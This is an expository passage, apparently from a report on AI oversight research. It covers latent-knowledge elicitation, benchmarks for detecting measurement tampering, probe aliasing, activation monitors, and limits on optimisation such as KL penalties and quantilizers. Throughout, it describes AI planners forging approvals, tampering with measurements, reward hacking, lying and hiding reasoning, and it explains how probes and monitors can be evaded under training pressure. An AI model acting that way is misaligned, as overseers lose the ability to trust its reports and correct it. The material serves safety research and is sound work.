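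In the bridge example, the direct translator reads b and the human simulator reads j. Both variables are available, because the planner needs the inspector's belief to forecast whether she will press the button. The two reporters agree on every training example that the labeller judged correctly. If she misjudged some, the human simulator fits the labels better, just as "labelled a bridge" fitted Demski's training data better than "bridge" did. When a plan sends the inspector a convincing false report about an unsound bridge, the translator answers "unsound" but the simulator answers "sound".

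Better labellers help only up to a point. If a team of engineers and divers labelled every example, a reporter that predicted the team's beliefs would reject many forgeries that fool the inspector, but it would still accept any that fooled the team.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that training may not favour the translator, even though looking up one fact seems simpler than simulating a person, because the predictor's concepts may be so unlike human ones that translation is the harder task. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and found a counterexample to each proposal they considered. That standard is demanding, and failing to meet it doesn't show how often an ordinary reporter would be a human simulator.

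### Four datasets with known answers

The first experiments came two years later, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Measurement tampering is corrupted approval in which several measurements are subverted together to look like success. The researchers built datasets in which each example has a text describing what happens, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that they knew but hid from the detectors.

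The examples fall into two sets. In the trusted set, the cases are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes wrong, and the detector gets no true answers to learn from. When all the measurements for an untrusted example indicate success, the example is a real positive if the success occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

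| Dataset | What the text describes | Measurements | Trusted training examples | Fake positives in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code in which a protector and a robber alter a list holding a diamond | Greatest shine, greatest hardness, printed contents | 5,000, using only simple actions | 10% of 20,000 untrusted examples |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target, written by GPT-4 | An auditor's check of the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | 11% of 3,825, in simple English | 13% of all examples |
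| Text properties | Rules for editing a text, where the truth is whether the last rule applies | Three features of the edited text | 25% of 5,313 | 2% of all examples |
| Function correctness | A short program and its tests | The result of each test | 10% of 113,560, four lines or fewer | 5% of untrusted examples |

In one fake positive from the vault data, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already rewritten the code that calculates shine and the code that prints the contents, so all three measurements indicate a diamond. One of the programs, by contrast, is supposed to add two numbers but returns twice the first, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody tampered with the tests, so this is a mistaken approval in the sense used for the bridge.

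The vault's 20,000 untrusted examples contain 2,000 fake positives and 8,000 real ones. Another 7,000 have only negative measurements, and the remaining 3,000 have a mix of positive and negative measurements.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones, and then tried to turn it into a detector. They could have simply asked a large model whether the diamond was there. But they expected that in hard cases this would bring out what humans think, because no text written by people contains answers that required superhuman understanding. Most of their techniques instead use a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the model's activations:

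- **Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering.
- **Dirtiness probing** separates trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure (PACE)** removes from the activations the direction that marks "all measurements positive", then trains a probe on the trusted set.
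- **Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the whole model to predict each measurement, but leaves the untrusted successes out when training it to predict whether all the measurements are positive.

None of these needs the real measurements of the plan under test, so a detector could judge a plan before anyone executes it.

The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the vault data, the techniques scored as follows:

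| Technique | AUROC on the vault data |
|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 |
| PACE | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 |

The paper is inconsistent about how close these results come to the ceiling, which is the score of a detector trained on the true answers. According to one passage, no technique came close on the vault data, but according to a summary table, four did. The table's description fits the AUROC scores better. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the best technique was at most 0.07 below the ceiling, and the weakest of the four was at most 0.11 below it.

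A small gap in AUROC can matter a great deal in use. Suppose the scores of real and fake positives follow normal distributions with the same spread. With an AUROC of 0.93, a threshold that lets through 5% of the fakes also rejects about 33% of the real successes. With an AUROC of 0.99, a threshold that lets through 5% of the fakes would reject only 5% of the real successes.

Even the weaker detector would help the town. On the hard bridge task with two checks, 8.1 good histories and 100 corrupted ones won approval. The detector would leave about 5.4 good ones and 5 corrupted ones, so the good share would rise from 7.5% to about 52%. This assumes that the detector works as well on bridges as on vaults, and that nobody has selected the plans by its score.

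People can also set the threshold without knowing which successes are real. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. The evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. In another test, the techniques performed about as well on kinds of action that were missing from training.

The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the evidence probe again did best but fell well short of the nearly perfect ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning failed. On text properties, the evidence probe beat the simple baselines, which trained on the trusted set or on the measurements alone. On programs, no technique beat those baselines. The underlying model was poor at predicting individual test results, with an AUROC of 0.77, so it may have had little latent knowledge to extract.

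One variation of the stories produced something like a human simulator. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the measurements would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The evidence probe then failed. They think it may have learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence rather than whether tampering took place. Training a whole model from scratch for the same task worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

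The vault test also leaves out a kind of corruption that matters for a planner. It excludes cases, half of the generated data, where the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have reported it even if it were absent. These correspond to a plan that builds a sound footbridge and also secures the button. The researchers reasoned that a detector of either diamonds or tampering removes the incentive to tamper, which is true if the detector's answer replaces the measurements. But if the town requires both a sound bridge and the inspector's approval, adding a forgery still raises the plan's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.9999, and a detector that looks only for unsound bridges will pass the plan.

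*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers any fact a predictor might represent. Roger and colleagues hoped that detecting tampering would be an easier and especially useful special case, covering nearly all situations in which people can measure a concrete outcome reliably as long as nobody interferes. A reviewer of the accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, doubted that such measurements exist for most important tasks. The objection applies to bridges, since no sensor can show in the first week whether a bridge will stand for a century.

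Later datasets have been more realistic. *MALT* (2025), released by the AI evaluation organisation METR, contains 10,919 labelled records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. In some, the agent exploits the task in an unintended way or underperforms on purpose. METR released the dataset because developers had few public examples with known answers for testing their monitors.

### The same approval for a different reason

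Tampering might be easier to detect than other latent knowledge, partly because failed attempts leave traces. If a plan replaces one camera's pictures but not the other's, the two disagree. When an honest plan fails, both cameras usually show an unsound bridge. The evidence probe relies on this difference.

Second, tampering changes why measurements agree. Two cameras normally both show a bridge because there is one, but they can also agree because someone replaced both files with forgeries. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, looks for this difference inside the predictor. It first identifies which internal steps lead to the prediction of success in trusted cases, then flags cases where other steps lead to the same prediction. By analogy, primes and Carmichael numbers both pass the Fermat test, but for different reasons.

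Roger and colleagues describe how an ideal version might work, with an imaginary assistant who understands the predictor's steps on trusted cases and nothing else. Applied to the bridge, it would go like this:

1. The assistant examines the steps by which the predictor forecasts the first camera's picture.
2. From those steps alone, she tries to deduce what the second camera will show.
3. If the steps include the familiar computation for "there is a sound bridge", she can deduce that the second camera will show one too.
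4. If they run through a swapped file, she has no basis for a prediction, and the method flags the plan.

This method would require no examples of tampering and no person who understands the plan. It does require the predictor to compute the state of the bridge once, use the result for both cameras, and handle difficult plans in roughly the way it handles simple ones. If the predictor used quite different internal steps on an honest design for a record-breaking span, the method would flag that design as well.

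Exclusion fine-tuning was a first attempt to use this structure. Its score of 0.89 on the vault only weakly supports the idea, because a version without part of the intended mechanism scored 0.90.

A detector that looks for signs of attempted tampering may also reject good plans when people other than the planner might tamper. Suppose a rival contractor tries to alter the photographs, but the planner protects them. The predictor's activations may contain as much information about interference as they would if the rival had succeeded. If the detector rejected plans in both cases, it would penalise the planner for protecting the evidence.

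### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe that works perfectly on trusted cases may be measuring the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a small game. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its instructions and is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the true bit or the prescribed answer, so the data can't show which one it has found. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

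In conversations with the rival, the two labels are opposites. For any probe fitted on the ally conversations, therefore,

AUROC as a truth detector + AUROC as a detector of the prescribed answer = 1.

The main test used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, after training by reward had taught it to lie in every tested conversation with the rival. A probe fitted on ally conversations scored only 0.006 as a truth detector in rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. By the equation, the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation identified the true bit perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, so the model still represented the truth in a form that a probe could read.

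A probe can still work despite aliasing. Two other models learned to give the rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes, fitted on the ally, scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth detectors. Careful validation on trusted cases doesn't show whether a probe will work on other cases. In another test, two probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with the ally but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival.

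The successful probe learned from about twice as many examples and had the true answers for some of the lies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The bit also appeared in the model's instructions, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In versions where the model had to infer the bit, no tested model deceived reliably.

Roger and colleagues' trusted sets have the same ambiguity, since their measurements always match the truth. A probe that followed the measurements would score about 0.5 on the vault, not close to 0, because real and fake positives have identical measurements.

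The town could try to fix this by including known forgeries among the training examples. It could stage some by holding a photograph in front of the camera or sending the inspector a false report. But it can stage only the forgeries it has thought of. This is one reason Roger and colleagues kept labelled tampering out of their trusted sets. To label a forgery, people need another way to find out the truth, and a capable system might defeat that method too.

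### Reading activations in 2026

Researchers can now read a good deal from a model's activations, though not dependably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has turned out to be more practical, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

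The need for such tools is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

One of the new translation methods avoids the human labels that cause trouble for ELK. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and nobody marks the descriptions right or wrong, so nothing directly rewards the first copy for writing what a person would believe.

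Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions either. A misleading description could receive the full reward if the second copy could still decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. For a planner, the equivalent would be a description showing that it had taken the inspection into account even though its stated plan never mentioned one.

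A simpler tool maps activations directly to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results in which an improved version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Applied to a planner, it might show the word "bribe", but the word alone wouldn't show whether the plan included a bribe or guarded against one.

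*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, also reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games its grader, and that probes can detect this signal in real time. This is evidence that models often represent what they are doing when they cheat. But the researchers could recognise these hacks, whereas ELK is hardest when nobody can tell whether the result is real. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

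### Selecting against the detector

A detector's accuracy depends on how the plans it checks were selected. Suppose the town carries out the plan with the highest predicted approval among those the detector passes. The planner is then selecting for "approved and not flagged", a new verdict that can also be wrong. If the detector misses 5% of forgeries, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 different forgeries is 99.4%. The search will then choose a forgery that the detector missed. This kind of selection had already made simple warning scores nearly useless for planners with faulty world models.

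Training against a detector can do more damage than searching, because training can change the activations that the detector reads. Suppose developers subtract a penalty λ from a system's reward whenever a probe detects tampering. Using the footbridge figures, three policies would earn these average rewards:

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Build honestly | 0.9 |
| Forge approval, in a way the probe detects | 0.999 − λ |
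| Forge approval, in a way the probe misses | 0.999 |

Any penalty above 0.099 makes honest work better than detectable forgery, but no penalty makes it better than forgery that the probe misses. Whether training finds a forgery that the probe misses depends on how hard it is to forge an approval without producing the activations that the probe detects. If every effective way of planning a forgery produces them, the penalty works as intended.

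Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a related effect. Dragan and Popa report that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

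It may be easier for a model to leave a thought out of its text than to plan without it, so its activations could remain more reliable than its written reasoning under the same pressure. The evidence is mixed. Jayabahu summarises a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner of models that try to evade probes. Probes that judged each token (a word or part of a word) separately became highly vulnerable, while two designs that combine evidence from the whole text remained robust. Ordinary training can weaken a probe too. In a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, probes scored an average of 0.376 outside the area they were trained on after reinforcement learning that never penalised the model for the probe's verdict. Jayabahu's own result suggests that such a score should not be taken as proof that the truth has disappeared from the activations.

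Roger and colleagues measured how well their detectors worked without putting any pressure on the system to evade them. They note that such pressure could deprive their best technique, the evidence probe, of its training data. The probe learns from forgeries in which some measurements indicate success and others don't. A system trained to avoid such disagreements will produce few of these examples, even if it still produces forgeries in which it falsifies every measurement. The researchers suggest that people could replace the missing examples by staging partial tampering themselves, or by training a separate copy of the system with lighter penalties in a setting where tampering does little harm.

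If detectors withstood this pressure, developers could use them to train honest systems as well as to monitor finished ones. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about lie detectors but adds that "the research is not there yet".

Developers can avoid much of the problem by using a detector only to decide whether to investigate. Suppose one training run in five produces a system that forges approvals, and the detector catches 95% of these systems and never flags an honest one. A system that passes on the first attempt has only about a 1.2% chance of being a forger. That figure no longer applies if the developers instead retrain the system after every alarm until the alarms stop. The system may have stopped forging, or it may only have stopped showing the signs, and the detector can't distinguish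 the two. A second detector that played no part in the retraining might, but only until the developers start retraining against it too.

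## Does selecting less strongly help?

Since a strong search tends to find the forgeries that a detector misses, the town could also search less hard, either by accepting any plan with a good enough score or by picking at random among the best few per cent. How much this helps depends on how the errors in the score are distributed, especially on how common very large errors are.

### How large errors change the result

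Suppose the town gives each plan a score U = V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is an error independent of V, and keeps only the plans that score at least t. Half of all plans are worth 10 and half are worth nothing, so a random plan is worth 5 on average. The table compares three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 5, exponential with a mean of 5, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x² (for x of at least 1).

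| Required score | Average value kept, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 5.05 |

To score 50, a worthless plan needs an error of 50 and a good plan needs an error of 40. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 50 is about 80 million times rarer than an error of 40, so practically every plan that passes is good. If errors follow the power law, it is only 1.6 times rarer, and at a required score of 1,000 the town keeps about one plan in a million and does hardly better than picking at random.

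Thomas and Kwa proved the general result in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an online post from 2023. Let V and X be independent, and let V have a finite mean. Let X be subexponential, which means that

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2

as x grows, for two independent errors X₁ and X₂. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it. If V also has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, then

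E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The proof compares the combinations of V and X that could produce a very high score. In one, V is moderate and nearly all of the score comes from error. The tail of X is so flat at that distance that the error is almost as likely to reach t + 2 as t − 2, so V keeps its original distribution and average. The rest of the proof shows that the other combinations are too rare to matter. A very negative V requires an even larger error. A fairly large V with a fairly large X requires two unusual events, which together are less likely than one enormous error. V seldom comes close to t by itself because it has the lighter tail.

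With light-tailed errors, stronger selection keeps raising the average V of the selected plans. The post's condition is that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) falls to zero as t increases, which holds for normal errors. If V has no upper limit, its average among the selected plans grows without limit as selection gets stronger. For example, if V and X are both standard normal, V averages 1.9 among the top 1% of scores and 3.5 among the top one in a million.

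### Weak, strong and benign forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum through the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring fraction α. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero as α shrinks, so further selection is useless. They call it strong if the correlation becomes negative, so further selection does harm. The exponential column is a weak case, and the power-law column becomes a strong one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign form, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and selection stays useful.

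A high correlation gives little protection when errors are thick-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting a fraction smaller than about √(ρ⁻² − 1) can then be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the town shouldn't select less than the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough for the score to remain a useful guide down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

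These results assume that error and goal are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption. Dependence can reverse the effect of selection even without heavy tails. If V and X are jointly normal, the expected value of V falls as the score rises whenever their covariance is below −Var(V). In that case, better plans have much lower errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet selection drives the goal's expected value towards minus infinity. The error has its thickest tail at the worst outcomes, so most of the highest scores come from those outcomes.

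### Does corruption behave like a heavy-tailed error?

An approval button can record only yes or no, so forgery can cause only a limited error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that a bounded score prevents the runaway rewards in their theorems. But a search can still choose corruption, as it did in the footbridge example, where the bribe scored 0.999 and the alternative scored 0.9.

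If the inspector records a number instead, corruption can resemble an extremely heavy tail, because writing 1,000 into a database takes no more effort than writing 10. If someone forges the score of 1 project in 100,000 and can enter any number, then as the required score rises, the chance of a genuinely outstanding bridge falls but the chance of a huge error hardly falls.

It is harder to defend the assumption that the error is independent of a project's value, since failing projects tempt people to cheat and a cheap bridge leaves more money for bribes. If the error is independent, selection can't leave the town worse off on average than a random choice. But if all projects average 5 in value and forged ones average 2, selection strong enough to leave only forgeries lowers the average to 2. Dependence could also help the town, if only very capable builders could get into the database.

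A counterexample in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how fragile the good case is. Let V be standard normal, and let the error X be normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every V. If X had that variance everywhere, the average V of the selected plans would grow without limit as the required score rose. Making the score exact for the best plans removes this benefit, because only plans of ordinary value then have errors large enough to reach a very high score. (The paper gives the limit of the average V as 0. It should be 1, because the highest scores come mostly from plans with V near 1.)

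Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed on most samples, though one model's results on random text were ambiguous. Earlier research had nevertheless found that optimising too hard against reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value explains the discrepancy.

### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

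Developers who train language models on human feedback often limit selection by penalising distance from the original model. If π₀ is the original policy and π the new one, training maximises

E[U(π)] − β · D_KL(π‖π₀), where D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit of distance is the nat.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this distance can be a poor guard against heavy-tailed errors. If the original policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original. The proof constructs them by raising the probability of rewards above a very large threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, while the distance shrinks to zero as t grows. The theorem holds without assuming independence.

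Under the power law from the table, the average proxy reward is 2, and the original policy gets a reward above a million once in a trillion attempts. If a new policy does so once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises to about 202, at a distance of 0.0017 nats from the original policy. A policy that instead gets a reward above a billion once in 10 million attempts has the same average at a distance of only 0.0000024 nats. If true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly change over such small distances, so practically all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

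Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that one reward model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02, so the penalty would have strongly discouraged this kind of exploitation for that model.

Using a different distance can close the gap in the theorem. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence in Russo's theorem on success conditioning. By this measure, both of the altered policies described above are at a distance of about 9.2, so aiming for rarer rewards no longer reduces the distance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits on Rényi divergences keep the gain in proxy reward finite for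 many heavy-tailed distributions, though not for power laws.

They also trained a small language model on a proxy reward whose extreme values they had exaggerated, and measured quality with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Under Rényi penalties, quality typically rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when a model attacked an unaltered reward model with token strings that did not have to make sense. In that case, the exploitation itself produced the heavy tail, so light tails on ordinary text are weak evidence about what a search will find. The experiments used the same β for every penalty, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability under Rényi penalties may have come from a stronger penalty.

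The trusted policy can also be the weak point. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that stays close to a predictive model of trustworthy people, rather than to the people themselves. In a new situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that those people would never take, because it has to give some probability to the hypothesis that they behave normally until some unprecedented event and then maximise reward. Switching to that behaviour adds a fixed number of nats to the system's divergence from the predictive model. That number depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the goal, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

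Cohen and colleagues found a mild version of this in an experiment. A language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. When its distance from the original model was limited to 20 nats over the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences accounted for most of the distance, and later ones added little. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons.

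A limit in nats can be looser than it sounds. If 1 project in 100,000 involves corruption, a limit of 10 nats lets a planner raise that rate to about 90%. To keep the rate to 0.1%, the limit would have to be about 0.0036 nats, which leaves hardly any room for improving the bridges.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, limits each action separately. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a researcher, introduces the method. The designers choose a base distribution D that they trust, such as the plans experienced builders would propose. The quantilizer ranks these plans by score and picks at random, in proportion to D, from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the builders, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a search for the best plan that D allows.

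Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the central property. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

The same holds for any set of plans, so a bad event that has probability p under the base distribution has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. If 1 in 100,000 plans from the base distribution is corrupted and q is 1 in 100, the quantilizer picks a corrupted plan at most 0.1% of the time, however highly those plans score. The same limit applies to taking the best of 100 random proposals.

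The next table assumes the worst case for the town, in which every corrupted plan ranks above every good plan, and every good plan ranks above every poor one. As in the earlier examples, 1 in 100 easy plans is good, compared with 1 in a million hard plans.

| Fraction q | Corrupted | Good, easy project | Good, hard project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
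| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On the easy project, a quantilizer with q at 1 in 100 is nearly ideal, whereas an exhaustive search would choose corruption every time. On the hard project, no setting works. Concentrating on plans as rare as 1 in a million would require a q of about 1 in a million, and the limit on corruption would then be 1,000%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%. Corrupted plans would already have filled the whole selected fraction. Selecting less strongly keeps the odds of good work against corruption from getting much worse, but on this project they start at 1 to 10.

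Taylor showed that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any method that makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the base distribution causes an average hidden loss of k, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q. The online post *when to use quantilization* points out that methods that settle on one action have no such protection, even if they penalise unusual behaviour, since that action might have an enormous hidden loss.

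Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if plans can be much worse than their scores indicate but not much better. If the losses the score omits are limited and the benefits it omits are not, either imitation or a full search offers a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. The quantilizer discards low-scoring plans, and one of those might bring an enormous benefit that the score omits, such as preventing a flood.

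In Carey's experiments with three simulated games, the trained optimisers gamed the score in every game, and the quantilizers achieved more of the real goal than the optimisers did. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, with q at 1 in 100. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers had to learn from samples of human play and could only approximate the ideal distribution.

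The protection weakens with repeated use. Over 1,000 independent projects, each with a 0.1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least one is corrupted is 63%. Applying the method to each step separately is worse, because the factors multiply. If the planner quantilizes each step at 1 in 100, a forgery that takes three steps could become 100³, or a million, times as likely. The designers should therefore rank whole plans. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decision problems and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

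Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The builders needn't always be trustworthy, but the town needs to know that corruption is rare among their plans. Establishing a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes a great many reliable records. The town also has to choose q. Everitt and colleagues applied a quantilising agent to corrupted rewards, but left open how such an agent could adjust its own threshold.

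*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result in favour of restraint. However little information designers can convey about the true reward, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem shows only that such a proxy and limit exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that limiting optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. The hard bridge project supports that judgement, but restraint loses almost nothing on the easy one.

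### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a planner that searches as hard as it can but allows for errors in its world model. It keeps a set of models whose combined probability, by its own estimate, is for example 95%. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, then follows the policy with the highest minimum. If a mentor (possibly a person) seems likely to do considerably better, the planner lets the mentor choose the action.

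This makes the planner reluctant to cause anything that has never happened before. For any such event, the set can include a model that fits all the evidence so far but predicts no reward once the event occurs. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic planner will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers choose, never be the first to cause such an event. The result covers every event up to a chosen level of complexity, so the designers don't have to list the ones they fear. In the long run, the planner also does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero.

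If nobody had ever edited the approval record, such a planner would probably never be the first to do it. But the guarantee covers only first occurrences, so one successful bribe in the planner's history could serve as a precedent for others. The planner may also miss a good design that nobody has tried.

Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to imitation. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people, which an ordinary predictor can't ensure. Both designs are impractical for now because they require an impossible amount of computation. A group of ordinary neural networks might replace the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse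 this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.
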